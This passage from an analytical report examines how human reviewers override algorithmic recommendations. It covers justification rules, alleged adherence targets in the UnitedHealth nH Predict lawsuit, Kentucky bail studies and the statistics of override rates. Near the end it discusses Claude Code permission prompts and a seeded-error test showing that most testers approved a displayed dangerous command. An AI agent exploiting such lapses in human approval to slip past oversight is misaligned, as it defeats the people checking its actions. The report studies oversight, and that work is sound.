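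The order of events also differs. The doctors had examined a patient and chosen a treatment before the prompt appeared, so they had a view to defend. An IPIC official sees the recommendation first and may have no view yet. A demand for reasons could discourage her from looking for grounds to disagree, an effect none of these trials tested.

Agreeing with a recommendation can also be the more drastic choice. In the antibiotic trial, a clinician who followed the advice prescribed nothing, and the box made it harder to take the more drastic step of prescribing. An official who accepts an enforcement recommendation is taking action against someone, so the box makes it harder to choose the milder option.

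### Why ask for reasons at all

Dropping the justification box altogether removes a deterrent to some overrides that should be deterred. A loan officer who rejects an applicant the AI recommended approving because of his accent can't write that in the file. She may invent a better reason, but it has to fit the documents, and a pattern of invented reasons is easier to investigate than a series of overrides with no reasons recorded.

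Reasons also make an appeal possible. An applicant who knows that the officer rejected him over an unpaid debt can show that he paid it. If the file records only that the software approved him and the officer refused him, neither he nor the person who hears his appeal knows what to answer. But someone harmed by a recommendation that the reviewer accepted needs a reason just as much, and the fact that the software recommended it is a weak one.

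Written reasons also help the organisation find faults that a count of overrides alone can't identify. If 25 of a month's 30 overrides cite an out-of-date address, the fault is probably in one database, and someone can repair it before it affects people whose reviewers didn't notice. The Home Office could do this by counting which of its listed rejection reasons officials tick for each business rule. As in Poland, though, a lack of complaints about a rule would not prove that the rule is good.

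### Who bears the cost

When reviewers have to give reasons only for disagreeing, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. A reviewer who is certain the recommendation is wrong will probably write the explanation anyway, but one who thinks it is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right may not. Over thousands of cases, those doubtful decisions will tend to follow the software.

Having to justify an override takes time and also exposes the reviewer to blame. She leaves a signed statement that a manager can read later, when everyone knows how the case turned out. If she was wrong, she has to defend her reasoning, whereas a reviewer who wrongly accepted the recommendation has no written reasoning to criticise and can say she followed the system's recommendation.

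The log that helps engineers find faults in the software can also help managers find staff who disagree with it too often. An organisation can reduce this risk by removing reviewers' names before sending their reasons to the engineers, and by using the names only when it has to examine a particular case, such as an appeal. This protects reviewers less in a small office, where everyone will guess who wrote what. If reviewers do not trust the protection, they will write reasons that protect themselves, and the log will become less useful for repairing the software.

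### Comparing the options

The reviewer from the earlier time budget has six hours for 240 cases and overrides 12 of them. Assume a written reason takes her one minute and a coded reason, ticked on a list, takes five seconds. The table shows how much time each option takes per day, and how much more explaining she has to do when she overrides than when she agrees.

| Reasons required | Time per day | Extra effort to override |
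|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Written, for overrides only | 12 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Written, for every decision | 4 hours | None |
| Coded, for overrides only | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Coded, for every decision | 20 minutes | None |
| Written, for overrides and a random 5% of agreements | About 23 minutes | 57 seconds on average |

Requiring no reasons makes it easy for staff to disagree with a recommendation. This suits a trial period in which the organisation wants to learn how often its staff really disagree with new software and can interview some of them afterwards. It also suits decisions that are easy to reverse. It is a poor choice where people have a right to appeal, because the file contains no reasons for them to challenge.

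Requiring written reasons only for overrides is defensible when the recommendation is nearly always right and departing from it does known harm, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a cold. Few AI systems have been shown to be that reliable for every type of case they handle. For the rest, the organisation can instead ask for a reason whenever the decision goes against the person concerned. A loan officer would then explain every refusal, even one the software recommended. An IPIC official would explain why she accepted a recommended enforcement action, but could reject one without comment.

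Requiring written reasons for every decision is the fairest arrangement in theory, and there is some evidence that making people answer for all their decisions helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had people carry out tasks in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid. Those who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of automation bias. But the reviewer in the example, unlike these participants, has to process 240 files a day. Writing reasons for all of them would leave her two hours for reading, or 30 seconds per case, when each case needs 60. She would soon be pasting in the same sentence. If the software also drafts a rationale that she can adopt with one click, only the overrides still need her own words, so disagreeing again takes more work than agreeing. Requiring reasons for every decision makes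 most sense when the decisions are few and grave, since someone who decides ten cases a day can explain all of them in ten minutes.

Coded reasons are quick to give, and an analyst can count them. They can't cover cases that nobody foresaw, so the list needs an "other" option that takes no more effort than the rest. IPIC's list falls short because reviewers who choose "other" must give an explanation. The order of the list also matters, since a hurried reviewer may tick whatever comes first. Using codes for agreements as well removes the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing, and adds 19 minutes a day. For example, an official might tick "checked the main case system, found no obstacle" before accepting a recommendation. She could tick it without checking, but some people will hesitate to make a false statement.

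Asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements hardly changes the effort, as the 57 seconds in the table show, but a reviewer can no longer be sure that agreeing will spare her an explanation. With 228 agreements a day and a 5% sample, she would have to explain about 11. If she had not read the file for one in ten of her agreements, the chance that the sample would include at least one of those is roughly 69%. She might read the file when the request arrives, which helps that applicant but hides her habit of agreeing without reading. The request should therefore come after she has entered her decision and before it takes effect, so that she can still change it, and the organisation should record how often she does.

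These options work well together. In a busy system like IPIC, requiring coded reasons for both acceptances and rejections, plus a written explanation for a sample of acceptances, would take each reviewer about half an hour a day at the speeds assumed here. Officials should also be able to withdraw an acceptance for at least as long as they can withdraw a rejection, which would take no extra time.

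## Targets, discipline and blame

A reviewer may need only a minute to explain an override, but she can face the consequences for years. Her manager may mark her down for departing from the recommendation too often, or a court may blame her if the case ends badly. Even a reviewer with the authority, time and information to disagree may therefore decide that overriding the recommendation isn't worth the risk.

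### A forecast of when patients will go home

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, they pay for rehabilitation in a nursing facility while the patient needs daily skilled care. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has these stays managed by its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long each patient will need to stay. Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth over the tool. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

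UnitedHealth explains who decides what in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors may end coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs the facility.

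A forecast of a 17-day stay does not propose a decision by itself, but it becomes a recommendation if managers expect the stay to end on day 17. The patients allege that managers did expect this.

### The alleged 1% target

The allegation comes from STAT, a health news site, whose reporters Ross and Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023. According to STAT's own summary, published with the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days forecast, and employees could be fired if they didn't follow the forecast almost exactly. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the target was originally 3%, and that the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer.

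The patients make the same allegations in their complaint and say the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the target, whether or not the patient needed more care. But they cite STAT for both the target and the discipline, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the reporting.

Such a target would constrain a coordinator more if it covered fewer patients. Suppose she has 50 patients with a forecast of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% target lets her depart from that total by ten days. One patient who gets an infection and needs ten extra days would use up the whole allowance, unless she sent others home early.

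She would probably miss the target even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose the stay each patient needs varies independently around the forecast, with a standard deviation of eight days, and everyone stays exactly as long as necessary. The total for 50 patients would then have a standard deviation of 8 × √50, or about 57 days. The table shows how often the total would fall within the target by chance.

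| Patients counted together | Chance of meeting a 3% target | Chance of meeting a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 14% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

A 1% target for a whole region could be a sensible check on the forecasts, but the same target for one coordinator would penalise her about six times out of seven even if she gave every patient the right care. STAT's word "overall" suggests a target for many patients together, while the journalists' association describes one for case managers. The public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

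An adherence target also makes the records unreliable as evidence of the tool's accuracy. If staff end stays close to the forecast because their jobs depend on it, the forecasts will look accurate in the records. A company could sincerely cite those records as proof that its staff had no reason to depart from the forecasts.

### The company's answer

UnitedHealth has said that the tool is merely "a guide" (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*). A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that claims about naviHealth being used to make adverse coverage decisions "are false" (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Two naviHealth managers said in sworn statements that medical directors review each patient individually against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The company has also offered documents to show that these doctors' pay did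 not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

If this is accurate, it rebuts the charge that software issues the denials, but not the charge about targets, because a coordinator could meet a target without denying anyone. She could check on a patient earlier, or refer a doubtful case to a medical director instead of approving more days. Suppose the directors end coverage in 60% of the cases they receive. If coordinators refer 40 patients in 100 instead of 20, and that rate holds, the number who lose coverage rises from 12 to 24, even if every director judges every case honestly.

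Some evidence also suggests that at least one director used the forecast. Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Another insurer covered that patient, and the director may have mentioned the forecast without relying on it. But a director applying only Medicare's criteria would have had little reason to mention it.

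### What the court has and has not decided

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law pre-empted them. He let the patients pursue two claims, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes him as saying that the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve them. UnitedHealth's documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the question is whether the company kept that promise.

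The promise resembles the one in the Cigna case, and it doesn't address the problem of targets well. A doctor who signs a denial because she fears for her job has still made the decision in a narrow sense. An insurer might therefore keep its promise even if its doctors could override recommendations in name only.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether the designers of nH Predict meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance metrics were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The judge disagreed and ordered the company to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. These documents could settle whether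 the target existed and whom it covered. The order did not extend to the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees or to the tool's source code.

The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a finding, not just an allegation, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor at the same time, and the contractor's staff or procedures could also have raised the rate.

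Neither ruling establishes that the company set a 1% target or dismissed anyone for missing it. The magistrate judge expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to the patients' lawyers in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). The lawyers were also opposing a new defence that the patients cannot claim damages that would in effect replace a premium approved by regulators. The schedule at that time gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class.

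### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The patients claim in their complaint that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", based on their claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. But they also say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about 1.8 reversals, and the other 998 denials would not be reviewed. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if all 998 were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

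Even the 0.2% is doubtful, because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If every appeal reached the right result, between about 10% and 98% of all denials were wrong, which is still far too wide a range to be useful.

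The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong. If 18 of those 100 patients appeal, along with two of the 900 whose denials were right, 90% of appeals will succeed even though only 10% of denials were wrong. Some reversals don't correct an error, because the patient may have sent in new records. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the patients suing UnitedHealth also accuse it of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody completes the process. If they are right, those reversals are evidence of legal tactics more than of bad forecasts.

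High reversal rates are not unique to nH Predict either. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed.

The reversals are still serious, since the 2023 figures imply that more than 300,000 denials were reversed on appeal. But they don't show whether staff could override the forecast. One would need to know how often a coordinator or medical director thought a patient needed more time but let the stay end anyway.

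### Kentucky's bail judges

A recommendation can change decisions even when nobody sets a target for following it. The best evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail before trial. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. This level came from a checklist that added up points for facts such as earlier failures to appear in court, not from a complex machine-learning model.

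In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the calculation of risk stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Organisations usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's decisions. In Kentucky, judges already had the score before the law added a recommendation. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys information, their decisions should not have changed. If it also protects them from blame, they should have become more lenient where the law recommended leniency, because a judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point out that she followed the recommendation. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the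 blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Judges became more lenient. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. But the law also changed other things, and Albright had to remove their effects.

The law also required police officers to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of people who came before judges. Albright therefore excluded those offences.

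She then compared defendants with scores of 13 and 14, on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of that gap came from the risk label itself, and some came from defendants just above the line more often having felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the gap grew by 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

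The hardest problem was that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may have been new information for judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40% more lenient decisions in these marginal cases.

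As a further check, she looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these people are low-risk, but their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

The study gives strong evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt they owed some respect to the legislature's wishes, or found it slightly easier not to give a reason. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with reduced liability, and she supports that reading with anecdotes. In Milwaukee, for example, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, committed a lethal crime.

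Kentucky also shows that a recommendation can influence reviewers who still often override it. If the share of cases without money bail rose by 15 points from 31%, judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases in which the law recommended against it. They had no adherence target to meet and could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone. These figures don't show whether the overrides were accurate.

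Immigration detention provides similar evidence. Hausman (2024), discussed by Albright, found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. An officer who released someone after the change could no longer say that the tool had advised it. But the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the fall may partly reflect different information about the detainees. Unlike the Kentucky study, Hausman's can't separate the two explanations.

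### How jurors treat a radiologist who disagrees

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues tested how outsiders assign blame. American adults acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about the AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

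| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Making it against the AI's advice, rather than with the AI's agreement, raised the share of people who sided with the patient by about 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Most of that difference was a penalty for disagreeing with the AI. When the AI made the same mistake, the radiologist fared only slightly better than with no AI, and those small differences could easily be due to chance.

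The jurors may have been fair. An AI that marks a suspicious area gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and someone who ignores a warning may deserve more blame than someone who never received one. But jurors see only the warnings that proved right. If nine out of ten marked areas are harmless, a radiologist has to dismiss most marks to do her job, and nobody sues her over the ones she dismissed correctly. Telling jurors the AI's error rate may help, and in the experiment it tended to make them less severe.

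The participants read a short description, without a trial or a discussion among jurors. The experiment also didn't include a radiologist who raised a false alarm by following the AI. The results are good evidence of how people react to one kind of error, but not enough to predict a real verdict.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

A reviewer's incentive can be written down simply. Let *p* be the chance, in her judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *a* be what it costs her personally to make an error with the machine, *b* what it costs to make one against it, and *k* what any override costs her, right or wrong. Agreeing has an expected cost of *pa*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b* + *k*. If she considers only her own interests, she will override when

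*p* > (*b* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *k* | How sure she must be that the recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no target | 1 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Errors against the machine cost three times as much | 1 | 3 | 0 | More than 75% |
| Equal blame, and a target | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | More than 75% |
| Unequal blame, and a target | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | More than 87.5% |
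| Equal blame, and a severe target | 1 | 1 | 1 | Even certainty is not enough |

Unequal blame makes her cautious, but it doesn't stop her from overriding when she is certain, because then she expects no blame. A severe enough adherence target can deter her even when she has proof, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides against her equally. If following the machine excuses her completely, *a* is zero and she never gains by disagreeing, even with proof.

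Most nurses and judges also care about the person in front of them, which makes them less willing to agree with a bad recommendation. They will sometimes override one even when doing so puts their careers at risk. An organisation that depends on this has a safeguard that works only when staff are willing to take that risk.

### Banning targets for agreement

The simplest remedy is to forbid any bonus, ranking or disciplinary step that depends on how closely a reviewer's decisions match the recommendations. Existing American rules on insurers address a different problem, which is coverage decisions made by AI alone. According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, federal guidance from 2024 states that algorithms cannot solely dictate Medicare Advantage coverage decisions, and a California law bars insurers from basing such decisions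 on AI alone. An insurer could comply with both by having a doctor sign each denial, and still rank its doctors by how often they agreed with the software.

A ban is easy to evade if it covers only targets that mention the algorithm. If the forecasts average 17 days, a target of 17 days for the average stay has much the same effect as a target for following the forecasts. The ban should cover any target that staff can meet only by following the recommendations. An assessor should look for such targets in bonus schemes and dashboards as well as in the policy on AI.

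Managers have a legitimate reason to watch agreement rates. A coordinator who extends every stay may be careless, and a loan officer who overrides mainly against one ethnic group may be discriminating. When a rate is unusual, managers can read some of the person's cases and base any discipline on what they find. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better than setting a maximum, since staff would reject sound recommendations to reach it.

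### Protecting overrides made in good faith

An employer can also promise not to punish an override that turns out badly if the reviewer examined the case, had a reason connected with it, and acted without an improper motive. Some such protection is necessary because even good judgement produces mistakes. If a reviewer overrides ten recommendations, each of which she correctly considers 60% likely to be wrong, she should expect to be mistaken about four times, whereas following all ten would produce about six errors. A manager who disciplines her for those four mistakes teaches her to follow recommendations that are probably wrong.

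The promise has to cover ordinary career damage as well as dismissal, which is hard to enforce because a manager who resents an override can give the reviewer worse shifts or a vague appraisal. Reviewers will judge the promise mainly by what happened to the last colleague who relied on it. An employer also can't bind juries or voters. It can pay a reviewer's legal costs and explain her decision publicly, but a judge who faces re-election will still worry about the defendant she releases against the AI's advice.

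Protection that is too broad would also cover people who override carelessly or out of prejudice. Requiring a written reason connected with the case reduces that risk but adds work.

### Judging agreements and overrides alike

Under a common standard, the organisation judges every decision by whether it was reasonable given what the reviewer could have known at the time. Reviewers can't defend a decision by saying the system recommended it, or be blamed merely for going against the system's advice. In the formula, this brings *a* and *b* closer together. The person who checks the decision should first see it and the file without the recommendation, so that agreement with the system doesn't influence her judgement.

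The common standard fails if managers apply it only to the cases they happen to notice. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 recommendations. It agrees with 950 and is wrong in 50 of those cases. It overrides the other 50 and is wrong in 15. A manager who checks every override and no agreements will find 15 errors and may conclude that disagreement is the problem. If she checks a random fifth of each group, she can expect to find about ten errors among the agreements and three among the overrides.

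Random checks matter most where one kind of error stays hidden. A judge hears when a defendant she released commits another crime, but never learns which of the people she kept in jail would have caused no trouble. Similarly, an insurer's accounts show the cost of every extra day in a nursing facility, but a patient who goes home too early may disappear from its records. To apply one standard to both errors, the insurer would have to find out what happened to some of the patients whose stays ended on time.

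A ban on adherence targets should come first of the three remedies, because neither of the others helps a reviewer whose correct overrides count against her. Holding overrides and agreements to the same standard costs more, since someone has to read the sampled files, but it makes the promise of protection more credible because staff can see managers questioning careless agreement too.

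## Measuring whether overrides happen and catch errors

An organisation can give its reviewers authority, time, information and protection from punishment and still not know whether they correct any errors. It probably knows its override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers override, because most software logs it. To interpret that rate, the organisation also needs to know how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those its reviewers caught, but few organisations collect either number.

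### Reported override rates

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including the risk that an inmate will commit another violent crime. Staff consult it when deciding on leave and parole. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, reports that the tool scores three kinds of risk by adding up points and two by logistic regression, a simple statistical model. About 100 staff act as "validators" and decide the final risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice official who says that the validators reach the same result as the algorithm in "95% of cases, if not more".

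That is an estimate from an interview, and some of the agreement arises because validators help prepare the system's inputs. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that they direct the collection of the information and are responsible for coding it correctly. Like the Polish counsellors, they can influence the result this way without overriding it.

Doctors override drug-interaction alerts, which usually follow fixed rules, far more often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which the override rate ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a lower rate of 37% for alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down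 certain painkillers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Users rejected Claude's plans for whole tasks much more often, 39% of the time.

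| Recommendation | Year | Source | What the figure counts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre profile | 2015 | Ministry letter | Profiles that counsellors changed | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi risk level | 2021 | Official quoted by AlgorithmWatch | Final levels that differ from the calculated one | 5% or less |
| Drug-interaction alert | Several years | Phansalkar and colleagues | Alerts that doctors overrode | 49–96%, median 87% |
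| Gene-based painkiller alert | 2020–2024 | *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* | Alerts that doctors overrode | 37% |
| Claude Code command or file change | Early 2026 | Anthropic | Permission prompts that users did not accept | 7% |
| Claude Code permission prompt | August 2026 | Anthropic | Prompts that users rejected | 3% |
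| Claude Code plan | August 2026 | Anthropic | Plans that users rejected | 39% |

These figures count different things, so they don't show that doctors are more independent than prison staff. RisCanvi produces a risk level for every inmate it assesses, whereas drug software only issues an alert when it finds a problem. Suppose it issues an alert for one prescription in 20, and doctors override 87% of the alerts. If the absence of an alert counts as a recommendation to go ahead, doctors go against the software in about 4.4% of all prescriptions, which is close to the Catalan rate.

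The Claude Code figures leave out every action for which users had switched off the prompts, so they don't count actions that users never saw and therefore couldn't reject. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

An average can also hide large differences between types of recommendation, as with the red and green job candidates. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. The alerts stopped 33% of the prescriptions across all three levels, but 97% at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level.

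### When reviewers override almost everything

An override rate close to 100% can mean that nobody is reading the recommendations, just as a rate close to zero can, though people tend to worry about the low rate. A doctor may, for example, be dismissing every alert unread. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the alerts that could have prevented harm.

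*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites an American hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review classed as clinically insignificant. A doctor who read every alert and overrode exactly the insignificant ones would have an override rate of 92%. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100% and miss about four important alerts per admission. These rates differ by only eight percentage points, so a hospital with an overall rate of 95% could not tell from that figure whether most of its doctors were reading the alerts. The hospital in the paper withdrew its system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

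### What an override rate can show

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they override by mistake. Correct overrides then make up *e* × *d* of all cases, and mistaken ones make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. The override rate *r* is the sum of the two:

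*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An organisation that knows only *r* has one equation with three unknowns. Even if it also knows *e*, it can't work out *d*. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong.

| | Reviewer A (*d* = 60%, *f* = 2%) | Reviewer B (*d* = 10%, *f* = 4.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 19 of 950 | 44 of 950 |
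| All overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |

If reviewer A catches six times as many errors as reviewer B but both override equally often, a manager who looks only at the override rate would think them equally good. Skilled and unskilled bail judges do in fact override about equally often.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones from their general readiness to override. The gap between the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f* reflects that ability. Someone who overrides 5% of cases at random has a *d* and an *f* of 5% each, which shows no ability to spot errors. Someone who overrides everything catches every error but also rejects every correct recommendation, so *d* means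 little unless *f* is reported with it.

Although *r* doesn't reveal *d*, it can limit it. The mistaken overrides can't number less than zero, so *e* × *d* can't be larger than *r*. Dividing by *e* gives

*d* ≤ *r* ÷ *e*

In Poland, the override rate *r* was 0.58%, or about six overrides per 1,000 profiles. If one profile in ten was wrong, those 1,000 profiles would have contained 100 errors, so counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of them. The maximum would be 1.9% if three in ten were wrong and 58% if only one in 100 was, in which case the low override rate would be no cause for alarm. These maximums assume that every override corrected an error. If half of the overrides were mistakes, the true figure would be half as high. The calculation also excludes any errors that counsellors avoided through their answers in the questionnaire.

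The bound works best when errors are common and overrides are rare. It is useless when *r* is larger than *e*. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, and if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they could be catching all of the dangerous ones or none. High override rates can be similarly uninformative. If 92% of a hospital's alerts are unnecessary and doctors override 87% of all alerts, they could have heeded every important alert or dismissed every one.

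*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, defend and test software, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is right in the long run but unfair over a short period. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 37% chance that 100 cases contain no errors, which would leave even a perfect reviewer with nothing to override. After 300 cases that chance falls to 5%, and it becomes reasonable to conclude that an operator with no overrides is not reviewing.

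### Deciding a sample of cases afresh

To estimate *e*, an organisation can draw a random sample of recent cases, remove the recommendation and the reviewer's decision from each file, and have competent people decide the cases again without a deadline. The estimate is the share of cases in which they disagree with the recommendation. If they saw the recommendation, it would influence them too, and the software would look more accurate than it is.

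The sample has to be fairly large. If 40 of 400 recommendations are wrong, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 13%. That would put the ceiling on the Polish detection rate between 4% and 8%. A sample of 100 would make the interval roughly twice as wide.

The same sample also gives a direct estimate of *d*, because the log shows how many of the 40 wrong recommendations the original reviewers overrode. This is probably the best evidence an organisation can get, since the errors are real and the reviewers made their decisions during ordinary work. However, accurate software produces few errors to study. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, 400 fresh decisions will turn up about four errors, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

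People who decide afresh also make mistakes, and these inflate the estimate. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no cases and a person deciding afresh is also wrong in 5%, independently. They will disagree in 9.5% of cases, almost twice the software's true error rate. It therefore helps to have two people decide each case separately and a third settle their differences. If the first two differ from each other as often as each differs from the software, the sample is no evidence that the software is worse than they are.

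The organisation must also define "wrong" before anyone starts measuring. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists checked a hospital's medication alerts and found that most were correct in content but many were irrelevant to the patient. The software's error rate is low if "wrong" means that an alert misstates the pharmacology, and much higher if it means that the doctor didn't need the alert.

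A reviewer may correctly override a recommendation because an applicant told her something that isn't in the file. People who judge the override from the file alone will then count it as a mistake. If the reviewer took notes on the facts, it helps to give them those notes, but not her decision.

### Seeding errors

When real errors are too rare to study, an organisation can place seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong, in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic published one of the largest such tests in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

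The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later results, but it also fits the idea that approving becomes a habit.

The 13.6% figure has limitations. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and a developer who might lose a week's work could be more alert. But the command was blatantly dangerous, and real errors are often harder to spot. Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so the company had an interest in showing that people do badly. It also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so *f* is unknown. Even so, the test shows how people respond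 when approval is plainly the wrong answer, which the 97% approval rate can't show.

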